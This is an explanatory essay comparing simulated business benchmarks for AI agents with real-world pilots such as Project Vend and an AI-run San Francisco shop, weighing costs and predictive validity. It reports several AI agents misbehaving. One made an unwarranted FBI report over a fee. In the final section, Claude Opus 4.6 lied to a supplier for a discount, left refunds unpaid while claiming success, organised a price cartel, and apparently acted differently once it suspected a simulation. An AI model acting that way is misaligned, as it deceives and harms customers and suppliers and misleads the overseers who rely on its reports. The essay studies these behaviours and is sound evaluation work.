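# When a Real-World Trial of an AI Agent Is Worth Its Cost Compared with More Simulation

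## The two kinds of test and how each works

A research group can test whether an AI system can run a small business by using a simulation or a real shop. The simulation is a program that imitates the customers, suppliers and bank balance, then scores how the system handled them. In a real-world trial, the group opens a shop with actual stock and customers and lets the system manage it. The money spent on buying a fridge, filling it and paying somebody to refill it could instead fund many more simulation runs, so a group that cannot afford both tests in full has to decide which it would learn more from.

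Much of the public evidence on that choice comes from Andon Labs, an AI testing company founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. In February 2025 it published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. By the end of March a real counterpart, Project Vend, was running in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and an AI-run café in Stockholm. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, the founders said they started with vending machines because any adult could run one, and because people walk past a machine in a good spot even when it is badly run, whereas a new online shop tends to go unseen.

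An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that uses tools to take many actions in a row towards a goal. It sends an email or looks up a price, chooses its next action based on the result, and continues until the task ends or somebody stops it. The scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and any other agents that supervise or assist it. A run is one complete pass of an agent through a simulated business, from opening balance to final score. A field pilot is a trial in which an agent does real work with real people and real money, usually at one site or a few.

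Either kind of test measures a model and its scaffold together, so a bad result doesn't show which of them failed. In *Project Vend*, its account of the pilot's first phase, Anthropic attributed many of the shop's errors to missing scaffolding and expected better tools and prompts to fix them. Andon Labs keeps the scaffold of its benchmark simple and identical for every model. The founders explained in Latent Space's *Reality* that they want to test the model without favouring one developer's product, though they admitted that even a simple scaffold may accidentally suit one model better.

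### A simulated day in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) starts the agent with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, six for small items and six for large. The program charges a $2 operating fee each day. If the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

Each day begins with a message that lists what customers bought and any new email. The agent can then use tools to read and write email, search the web, check the stock in its storeroom and look at its bank balance. Each use advances the simulated clock by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. Another tool skips to the next morning. If the agent replies in plain text without using a tool, the program sends it a fixed message reminding it to continue its mission.

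At each step the model receives only the most recent part of its history, which is 30,000 tokens in the standard set-up (a token is a word or part of a word). For anything older, it relies on notes it has saved in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a database that it can search by meaning.

To buy stock, the agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If an email address belongs to a real wholesaler, the agent gets a reply the next day, but the wholesaler never sees the message. Instead, the program looks up facts about the company with Perplexity, a search service, and then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a plausible reply from them. A valid order must include the products and quantities, the delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach the storeroom a few days later, and the agent gets an email saying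 they have arrived.

The main agent cannot operate the machine directly, so it sends written instructions to a second, smaller agent that can load the slots, collect the cash, set the prices and count the remaining stock. The main agent can also question this sub-agent about what it did. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they split the work this way because a person would do the sub-agent's job in a real deployment.

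Goods due on a given date may arrive later in the day, after the agent's morning round. Agents that tried to restock that morning got an error message, and many of these runs then failed, although checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem. In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Once a day the program works out what customers bought. For each product GPT-4o has supplied three numbers, which the program stores and reuses: a reference price, the base sales at that price, and the price elasticity, meaning how strongly sales respond when the price moves away from the reference. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words. In the simplest form that fits their description, it runs:

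units sold = base sales × (1 + elasticity × percentage difference from the reference price) × factors for weekday, month and weather × variety factor + random noise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soft drink has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 8 cans and an elasticity of −1.5. The agent charges $2.50, which is 25% more, so sales fall by 37.5%, to 5 cans. A sunny Saturday in June might multiply that by 1.4, to 7. The variety factor rewards a good mix of products and cuts sales by up to half for an overcrowded one. Finally, the program adds the noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of cans in the machine. If the result is still 7 but the machine holds only 4 cans, the agent reads in its next morning message that 4 were sold, and it is not told that three more people would have bought one.

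Customers in the original Vending-Bench never speak, so none of them asks for a discount, complains about a stale sandwich or requests something the machine doesn't stock. An attentive agent can still profit from patterns in sales. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that sales were higher on weekends, which the designers had built in. The suppliers do talk, but a model plays them, and the founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they had instructed it only to act as a supplier and answer email, with no hostile intent. Vending-Bench 2, the later version, added adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores.

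A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash in the bank and in the machine plus its unsold goods, valued at the wholesale price the agent paid. Because unsold goods count, an agent can score well while holding a lot of stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up a lot of stock in its highest-scoring run by ordering new goods when it could have restocked the machine from its storeroom.

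Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs, and the results varied so much that a single run could have been misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, well above the $844.05 of the one person who played the same game for five hours, but its worst run ended at $476, below its opening balance. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well once and failed within days the other four times.

Reruns also let a tester change one thing while keeping everything else the same. Backlund and Petersson tried daily fees of $0, $2 and $5 with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model didn't sell more when it paid no fee, even though it had more money for stock and more time to learn. Without a fee, it tended to get stuck skipping from one day to the next.

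### A working day in Project Vend

The shop that opened in Anthropic's office in the spring of 2025 was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The founders told Latent Space that they chose an office because they expected vandals to wreck a machine in a public place, and Anthropic, already a customer for their tests, offered the space.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff nicknamed Claudius. According to its written instructions, it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The instructions also included an opening balance, the addresses of the machine and the storeroom, and rough limits on what each could hold. They stated that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for free.

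A typical sale began with a message on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat system. An employee might ask for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. The agent searched the live web, and in that case soon found two sellers of Dutch products. It then had to choose a quantity, order from a wholesaler, write to Andon Labs when it needed somebody to fill the fridge, and set the price on the checkout screen. The customer took the item and paid, for a time through the payment app Venmo. The agent also stocked things other than snacks, with Anthropic's permission.

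Memory worked much as it did in the simulation. The shop's full record would have exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the agent kept notes on things like its current balance and expected cash flow, and consulted them later. Unlike in Vending-Bench, the agent could not skip to the next morning, so even a slow day took a full day to run.

The customers made the larger difference. They argued with the agent, teased it and suggested new lines of business. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and colleagues then ordered other metal objects. The formula in Vending-Bench could have computed the daily sales of a tungsten cube if an agent had stocked one, but it could not have produced the request.

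Anthropic ran the shop this way for about a month and tracked its net value. The shop lost money, and its value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

### How much of each test is real

In Project Vend, the people, goods and payments were real, but the agent's dealings with wholesalers were simulated. Anthropic had built the agent's email tool for the experiment, and it could not send real email. The agent's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's instructions also implied that customers' messages came by email, when they came through Slack.

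Conversely, Vending-Bench is a simulation with some real parts. Its agents search the real web, and its simulated suppliers answer only messages sent to real addresses, with replies that draw on facts about the real company. Two runs some months apart may therefore find different web pages, which limits how exactly a test can be repeated.

It is more useful to ask which parts of a test are real: the buyers, the suppliers, the staff, the money or the outgoing messages. Trials have combined real and simulated parts in different ways, and together they cover most of the range between a pure simulation and an ordinary business.

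By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes agents that chose their own stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs staff to help with ordering and restocking. A person reviewed outgoing email and stopped one message in which an agent proposed that the business license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The customers were real people, but AI researchers are a poor sample of vending machine customers. On most days several customers at each site also tried to trick the agent, which Andon Labs concedes may make the trial less realistic.

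In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent could compare suppliers in a web browser but could not pay them, so a person had to approve each purchase. Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), explains that the company went beyond the benchmark because simulations "only get you so far".

The shop on Union Street in San Francisco and the Stockholm café are near the fully real end. In both, the public walks in off the street and the agents deal with human staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, says the move from the office machine to shops and cafés took about a year. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, says the agents in both places concluded that they needed employees, posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired some of them.

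Petersson also describes a hybrid. A real deployment happens only once, so a single incident can't show whether the agent would do the same thing nine times in ten or almost never. He calls this the "N equals one" problem. His team therefore copies a real deployment at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues it in simulation as many times as they like. In one case they gave copies of an AI-run radio station the same request 25 times for each of several models.

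The copies are also meant to reduce simulation awareness, meaning signs in a model's output that it treats its situation as a test or a game. Petersson reports a dramatic drop, largest in the first few exchanges after the copy, but gives no figures. Because each copy has to start from a real shop, the method makes a pilot more useful but doesn't replace it.

A group with a fixed budget can therefore spend it on real conditions for the parts of the agent's work it is unsure about. If it worries about how an agent handles customers who haggle, it needs real customers but can use a pretend wholesaler, as in Anthropic's trial. If it worries about fraud by suppliers, testing the agent in an office full of friendly colleagues adds little.

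A real-world trial is hard to speed up, even with more money. Most runs of Vending-Bench took between five and ten hours, and the longest-lasting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got through 222 simulated days. Even if that run took the full ten hours, the simulation was about 500 times faster than real time. Five simulated runs can also happen at the same time, whereas doing this with real shops would require five sites and five sets of customers.

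The table sets the original Vending-Bench against the first phase of Project Vend.

| | Vending-Bench (February 2025) | Project Vend, first phase (spring 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same balance, fee and rules each time; testers can change one setting and rerun | None; nobody can replay the month with the same customers and requests |
| Number of instances | Five runs for each of nine models | One shop, one model |
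| Speed | Five to ten hours for a run that may cover months | One day per day, for about a month |
| Realism of the people | A formula for the buyers, a language model for the suppliers, a sub-agent for the person who restocks | Real buyers, though all from one AI company; real people restocking; Andon Labs in the role of wholesaler |
| What a mistake costs | A lower score; the next run starts again at $500 | Real money and goods, and the time and patience of customers; no stray email to outsiders, because the tool could not send any |

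## Working out what each option costs

A group choosing between simulated runs and a real shop can compare them on one sheet with four rows: money, calendar time, staff attention, and the date when newer models will have made the result out of date. The money row needs to separate one-time costs, such as writing the simulator or fitting out the shop, from costs that grow with every run or month. A lease may also continue after the test has stopped. The group then subtracts income from sales. Every expense belongs on the sheet, whoever pays it, and so does a founder's time, even though nobody invoices for it.

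### The price of a simulated run

Most of the running cost of a simulation is the model, which developers charge for by the token. TechFeed puts one run of Vending-Bench 2 at 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson reported more than 20 million tokens for the original benchmark. Developers charge several times more for the tokens a model writes, called output tokens, than for those it reads. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unsigned summary of the benchmark, describes the 60 to 100 million as output tokens.

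That is hard to believe, because the model would have to write roughly 17,000 to 20,000 tokens per message in a job that consists mostly of short emails and stock checks. According to the same summary, the program trims the agent's history at 69,000 tokens, so an agent that wrote this much would start to lose its record of earlier work after about four messages. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a rival benchmark (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents ran online shops for a simulated year, and each turn added 431 tokens to the history for one model, 1,058 for another and 2,759 for a third. Even at the highest rate, 6,000 messages would come to less than 17 million tokens.

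The rest are probably tokens the model reads. The scaffold sends the model its recent history again at every step, and the developer charges for reading it each time. Petersson said in a talk that a Vending-Bench 2 run takes about 2,000 turns. That works out to 30,000 to 50,000 tokens a turn, about what an agent would reread if its history stayed somewhat below the 69,000-token limit. Some models also write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and Fan and colleagues' figures may not include it, so some of the rest may be tokens the model writes. One trial run would show the split, because the bill lists tokens read and tokens written separately.

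Until then, the sheet should give a range. Suppose a leading model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and that five runs use 300 to 500 million tokens in total.

| What the tokens are | Cost of five runs |
|---|---|
| All written by the model | $7,500 to $12,500 |
| 10 million written (2,000 turns a run, 1,000 tokens a turn), the rest read | $1,700 to $2,700 |
| The same, with 90% of the reading at a cached price of $0.50 per million | about $530 to $720 |

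The last row depends on prompt caching. The developer stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text, though it may add a fee for storage. How much this saves depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold drops the oldest message at every turn, the beginning of the history keeps changing and the model can reuse almost nothing. Fan and colleagues' scaffold removes about 60,000 tokens at once when the history reaches 120,000, so the beginning stays the same for many turns.

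### Building and checking the simulator

A group that can borrow a simulator avoids most of the one-off cost. Fan and colleagues have published their code. According to their comparison, neither version of Vending-Bench is open, so an outside group that wanted to use one would have to write its own or reach an agreement with Andon Labs.

Their own project, described in a paper with eleven authors, gives an idea of what goes into building a new simulation. It has 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, drawn from the records of Alibaba's online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, and gives the agent eighteen tools. A demand model calculates sales from price, season, promotions and the shop's reputation, and a calendar adds natural disasters and supply shocks. Fixed rules determine what each supplier will charge and accept, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent.

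Suppose a smaller project needed two engineers for three months at $15,000 a month each, for a total of $90,000. Fan and colleagues ran eighteen models five times each, and the building cost would be $1,000 a run if spread over those 90 runs. A group that needed only five runs would pay $18,000 a run, not counting tokens. Building a simulator therefore makes sense mainly for a group that expects to test many models or many versions of a scaffold.

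Part of the engineering goes into reducing noise. Fan and colleagues object that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so the replies are erratic and the agent can manipulate them. In their benchmark, rules set every price and a language model only words the replies. They go too far in attributing every difference in outcome to the agent rather than chance, because a model's own answers still vary from run to run. Four of their eighteen models went bankrupt in some runs but not others. Fixed rules may still reduce the number of runs a group has to pay for.

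Checking the runs also takes staff time. A run of 2,000 turns at about 1,000 tokens each produces some 2 million tokens of new text, or roughly 1.5 million words, which would take one person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading just 5% of five runs takes 25 hours, which costs $1,875 at an assumed $75 an hour, more than the cached token bill. Skipping the reading is risky because testers can't see from a score alone that a run collapsed over something as small as the time of a delivery.

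### What Andon Market costs

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop on Union Street, started with $100,000 in a bank account and instructions to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, gives the rent as $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, or $270,000 in total. The rent alone is therefore 2.7 times Luna's starting budget. Backlund told Observer that he hopes to keep Luna running for all three years.

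One of Andon Market's workers earned $24 an hour and the other two earned $22, without health benefits. The opening hours on the shop's website add up to 56 a week. If one person works at a time, wages come to $1,232 to $1,344 a week, or about $5,300 to $5,800 a month before payroll taxes. Overlapping shifts would add to that, and Observer reported two full-time employees.

The model is a large expense. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), citing T3n and Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the first five months. Luna works around the clock and handles the shop's banking, bookkeeping and security cameras as well as its orders and prices. At about $4,000 a month, running Luna for three weeks costs more than simulating a year in Vending-Bench 2, even under the most expensive interpretation of the token figures.

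After those five months, in mid-September 2026, the shop was still trading. It had taken about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Its sales had roughly matched the bill for the model that ran it, leaving nothing for rent, wages or stock. Observer reported that Luna had estimated monthly costs of roughly $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Actual takings averaged about $4,000 a month. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying Bloomberg, gives Luna's break-even point as about $500 a day, compared with the roughly $130 a day the shop took.

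Luna's cost estimate also looks too low. Rent and one worker use up about $13,000 of the $14,300, which leaves less than $1,500 for stock and everything else. The model costs more than twice that, so the estimate probably leaves it out.

The bank balance has a similar gap. It fell by just under $40,000 in five months, which is well below what the pilot cost. If the takings went back into the same account, the account paid out about $60,000. Over the same period, rent came to $37,500, wages for one worker at a time to between $27,000 and $30,000, and the model to $20,000, for a total of at least $84,000 before any stock, paint or insurance. Unless the workers put in far fewer hours than the website advertises, Andon Labs must have paid at least about $25,000 from other funds. That may include wages, since SFist reports that Andon Labs itself employs and pays the staff.

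At the same rates, rent, wages and the model would cost a little over $600,000 over the full lease. Sales at the current pace would recover about $144,000 of that.

These figures exclude the time of Andon Labs' own people. Petersson told Business Insider, in an interview that SFist cites, that the founders helped with the lease, permits and other legal matters. An Andon Labs employee was Luna's main human contact, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site, Luna described passing broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board" and asking staff or the Board to do physical tasks. At $75 an hour, every ten hours of such help per week would have added $16,500 over the five months.

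### A smaller field pilot

An office machine avoids the two biggest bills, rent and shop staff. It also puts little stock at risk. Anthropic told its agent that the machine held about 10 items of each product and the storeroom about 30. If a machine sold 20 products at a wholesale price of $2 each, filling both would cost $1,600.

Staff time then becomes the main expense. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that its network of machines was still small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. The company used language models to review the rest of the agents' output, which adds to the token bill. Even so, the machines had made no meaningful profit "despite regular intervention". If one machine takes ten hours of staff time a week at $75 an hour, that costs $3,000 every four weeks, nearly twice the value of the stock. Hand monitoring also gets no cheaper per machine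 as the network grows.

A small pilot can keep costing money after it has stopped producing new information. Lichtenberg says the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". The cost sheet for an office machine should therefore have an end date, even if no lease requires one.

### How soon the result goes out of date

Andon Market opened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. News Anyway reports that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 by July. The $20,000 in sales therefore came from at least two models, and the total doesn't show how much either would have sold over the whole period. The trial provides less than four months of evidence about how Sonnet 4.6 runs a shop.

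Andon Labs planned to switch its shop to new models as they came out. In *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson told the television station KTVU that the founders would always try to use the best model available, which he thought might eventually make the shop profitable. Keeping an old model would make little sense if the goal is profit. For a group comparing two models, though, each switch ends one short pilot and starts another, with the shop's reputation and leftover stock carried over.

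A benchmark can keep up with new models much more easily. Claude Opus 5 competed in a round of Vending-Bench Arena, the version in which several agents sell at the same location, within a day of its release in July 2026. Less than a week later, TechFeed reported that the model's final balance averaged $11,181.87 over five solo runs of Vending-Bench 2, the highest in the table. Andon Labs may have had a head start, since its main business, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, is testing models for developers before release. An outside group with a working simulator would have to wait for the release, but could still expect a result within days.

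Benchmarks go out of date too, though more slowly. Epoch AI notes that version 2 of Vending-Bench added difficulties such as delayed deliveries. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so comparing an old model with a new one means rerunning the old model, if its developer still offers it.

Some findings from a pilot remain useful after the model is replaced, because things like the cost of a permit or customers' reactions to a telephone checkout don't depend much on which model is in charge. The records can also be reused. Andon Labs took the case of an employee whom Luna had dismissed for lateness and replayed it on seven models, using some tokens and a little staff time.

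The row needs both the date the result will arrive and the date a newer model is likely to replace the one under test. If the result will arrive after the newer model, the pilot can still provide evidence about shops, customers and staff, but not for choosing between current models. The filled-in sheet below uses the figures above, with staff time at $75 an hour.

| | Five simulated runs | Small office machine | Andon Market, first five months |
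|---|---|---|---|
| Money before the start | Little with open code; about $90,000 to build | Fridge and tablet; about $1,600 of stock | Fit-out, permits and first stock; a $270,000 lease |
| Running money | $530 to $12,500 | Stock and the model's bill | At least $84,000 plus stock, less $20,000 in takings |
| Calendar time | Days, after any months spent building | A month or more | Five months, with 31 left on the lease |
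| Staff attention | 25 hours to read 5% of the output | About $3,000 every four weeks at ten hours a week | $16,500 for every ten hours a week |
| When a new model appears | Rerun the same week | Start another pilot of the same length | Start again, or accept a mix of models |

### Costs that are easy to leave out

Pilots usually look cheap because the people who keep them running are already on salary. The simplest remedy is for everyone involved to log their hours from the first week, including time spent fixing the agent's mistakes. When Luna muddled the staff schedule and the shop closed for three days, the rent still cost about $250 a day and somebody had to sort out the shifts. If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs arrange the worker's pay, according to bzh.life. etailment reports that they have also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment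 law. A host without a lawyer on staff would have to pay for one.

Reported losses also need checking. In late April The Star wrote that the shop had lost $13,000, while Sources wrote that Luna had spent about $13,000 running it. Both can be right only if the shop had sold nothing, so at least one description is imprecise. The estimate should also include the cost of stopping early. If Andon Labs had closed the shop after five months, it would still have faced up to $232,500 in rent, unless the landlord released it or another tenant took over.

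Groups tend to count only the final runs when they estimate the cost of simulation. Engineers also run a new simulator many times to find its faults, and each full-length test run costs as much as a final one. Simulated suppliers and any sub-agents use tokens too, and each extra model or set of instructions a group tries needs its own runs. Halving the uncertainty around an average takes four times as many runs. Sources reports that Andon Labs runs its benchmark hundreds of times. At the prices assumed earlier, a hundred runs would cost between about $11,000 with good caching and $250,000 if all the tokens were output. The higher figure would be close to the rent on Andon Market for its entire lease.

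## Testing in simulation first, and how far to trust the result

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports model costs for a simulated year of $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The highest of these is a little more than three days' rent on Andon Market.

However little a simulation costs, its usefulness depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well its scores predict results in the field. A simulator can be very good at comparing two versions of an agent and still poorly predict how much either would earn in a real shop.

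### The simulated businesses now in use

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the single machine, the $500 and the $2 daily fee of the original. But it lasts a simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end, so unsold stock no longer helps the score. Andon Labs also made the simulation harder. Besides the hostile suppliers and late deliveries, trusted wholesalers can go out of business and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The company based these problems on ones it had with its own vending machines, so its earlier pilots helped make the simulator more realistic.

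In Vending-Bench Arena, competing agents can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. According to TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human names, so none could tell which model it was dealing with.

E-Commerce Bench, from Fan and colleagues, gives the agent ¥100,000 and lets it run up to four online shops. The marketplace holds the money from each sale for nine days, and the agent must then remember to withdraw it, so a profitable shop can still run out of cash. *AutoVend*, from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines in factories, campuses, housing blocks, shops and offices. The machines share a warehouse, and each restocking visit to a machine costs a flat ¥35.

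Two other benchmarks leave out bargaining with suppliers. In YC-Bench, by Muyu He and colleagues, the agent runs a startup for a year and its clients follow fixed rules. RetailBench, by Linghua Zhang and colleagues, simulates 180 days in a supermarket using real product data.

| | What the agent runs | Length | Customers or clients | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine | A year | A sales formula, plus refund requests | Played by a language model; some dishonest |
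| Vending-Bench Arena | One machine beside rival agents | A year | As above, but they can choose a rival's machine | As above, plus trade with rivals |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops | A year | A sales formula | Rules decide, a language model words the reply; about a quarter dishonest |
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines | 180 days | A formula fitted to real sales, with random variation | Fixed costs and delivery times |
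| RetailBench | One supermarket | 180 days | Based on real retail data | No bargaining |
| YC-Bench | A startup | A year | Clients that follow rules | None to bargain with |

These designs differ most in whether a language model or a set of rules decides what the other parties do. A supplier played by a language model can respond to a proposal the designers never thought of, but its prices are erratic and a persuasive agent can talk it into selling below cost. In E-Commerce Bench, which uses rules, each supplier has a hidden minimum price, and the software refuses any sale at a price other than the one the rules set.

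That control narrows what the agent can try. The agent must pay for every order in full when the deal closes, so it cannot offer a supplier a share of sales in place of cash, as a small shopkeeper might. The rules can also produce the same error in every run. In some E-Commerce Bench product categories, the sales formula treats a price below the reference the same as a price above it, so a discount reduces sales. An agent that has learned from ordinary retail to cut the price of slow stock would lose money by doing so. More runs reduce the random error from language-model suppliers, but they don't correct mistakes in the rules.

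### What simulation settles well

Simulation is good at ranking models if the tester looks at the spread of results as well as the average. The standard deviation in the table below is roughly how far a typical run falls from the average. For Vending-Bench 2, the spread is the ± figure on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

| Test and agent | Runs | Average final score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
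| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | ¥1,431,000 | standard deviation ¥314,000 |
| E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 | 5 | ¥702,000 | standard deviation ¥616,000; two bankruptcies |
| AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | ¥309,350 | standard deviation ¥34,090 |
| AutoVend, Kimi K3 | 3 | ¥91,520 | standard deviation ¥41,750 |
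| AutoVend, simple rule-based program | 3 | ¥208,730 | standard deviation ¥2,260 |

On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the uncertainty in that gap is about $1,075, so the two models are effectively tied. Astra's lead of $4,333 over Opus 5 would then be about four times its uncertainty. If the ± figures are standard errors, the lead is only 1.8 times its uncertainty, and a careful group would want more runs before relying on it.

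GPT-5.5's average on E-Commerce Bench doesn't describe any of its five runs. Two went bankrupt on the 17th simulated day, before any revenue had reached the bank. If those two ended near zero, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million. Anyone choosing an agent for a real shop would care more about the two early bankruptcies than about the average.

A ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most on E-Commerce Bench but sent 18.5% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers, while Claude Opus 4.7 sent 0.12% and ranked in the middle on earnings. Fan and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first among the open-weight models (those whose developers release the model itself) and first on learning from repeat orders. The code is published, so others can check the results.

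AutoVend also compares the models with a simple program, and every group should do the same before it opens a shop. Shi and colleagues' program orders stock from a 30-day average of sales, restocks weekly and tests small price changes. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs did better than the program, but none of the twelve runs by the other four models did. A group whose agent loses to a program this simple has little reason to pay for a field pilot, unless it wants to study something other than profit.

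Rerunning a simulation with one setting changed can also suggest why a model does badly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs then reran the model with less reasoning effort, the setting for how much it thinks before acting. Lowering this from "Max" to "High" improved the results a lot, though they stayed below those of Opus 4.7.

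Andon Labs' explanation is that long reasoning uses up the limited amount of text the model can hold at once. The scaffold then has to compact the history into something shorter, and the agent loses details. At "Max", Opus 4.8 compacted more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. The rerun doesn't prove this explanation, because lowering the effort also changed the quality of the reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the effort at "Max" and change only the point at which the scaffold compacts. Still, a real shop couldn't have provided even this much evidence, because the season and the stock change along with the model.

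The finding may not carry over to another model. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's scores stayed in roughly the same range when Andon Labs varied the effort. A scaffold setting therefore needs a new test whenever the model changes.

The other good reason to simulate is to study rare and damaging events. Ten of the 90 runs on E-Commerce Bench ended in bankruptcy, at no cost beyond the tokens. Its agents also struck 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, and 943 of those were for items that the agent bought from the same fraudulent supplier at least twice. No message tells the agent which supplier sent a bad batch, so it has to work that out from its own records. A group that found this problem in simulation could add a supplier history to its scaffold before risking real money.

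Five runs are enough to find such a weakness but far too few to measure how often it does harm. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of money lost to fraud had a standard deviation across runs that was larger than its average. Agents also face only the events the designers thought to include, in this case five kinds of scam.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Shi and colleagues checked their simulated customers against real sales, using six months of records from 99 machines run by a commercial vending company. They fitted the demand formula to the earlier records, then gave it the actual shelf contents of 67 machines over the following eight weeks and compared its predicted sales with the real ones.

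Simulated total sales came within 0.7% of actual sales. For a single machine in a single week, the error averaged 47% of sales, against 56% for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks. Within a machine, the correlation between simulated and real product rankings was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulator is therefore a good guide to a large network of machines but a rough one to a single machine, which is what most pilots consist of.

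The check did not cover how customers respond to prices. Shi and colleagues set the price elasticity by hand, at between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site, and also assumed the profit margins. Suppose a drink sells for ¥10 and costs ¥6.50, and the agent raises the price by 10%. With an elasticity of 3, sales fall by about 25% and profit falls by about 3%. If the real elasticity were 1.5, sales would fall by about 13% and profit would rise by about 11%. An agent could therefore learn in simulation to avoid a price rise that would increase profit in the real machine.

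Formulas can't simulate a conversation, so tests of agents that talk to people often use a language model to play the customer. Two studies from 2026 compared these simulated customers with real ones. For *Lost in Simulation*, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately hard ones, so a tester can't correct for the error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

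Xuhui Zhou and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customer across 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They seldom showed frustration or left a request unclear, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Both studies looked at short service conversations, so they don't measure how wrong a simulator would be about a shop that deals with the same customers for months. They do suggest that it would probably make the agent look better than it is. An agent that holds its prices against polite simulated customers has not been tested against an annoyed colleague who keeps asking for a discount. Before a pilot, a group can run a small test in which twenty colleagues write to the agent as if it ran the office shop, and then simulated customers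 ask it for the same goods. If the colleagues get much larger discounts, the group should distrust the simulator's profit figure.

### When a model suspects that it is in a simulation

Even realistic simulated customers are a problem, because the agent may guess that they are not real. In its Vending-Bench runs of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" and "the simulation", according to Claude World. It also falsely told one supplier that it bought only from them, and got a 40% price cut. It left refunds unpaid and listed this among its successes at the end of the year. In Arena, it organised a price cartel. Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports Andon Labs' comment that models are known to misbehave when they believe they are in a simulation, and that Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in one.

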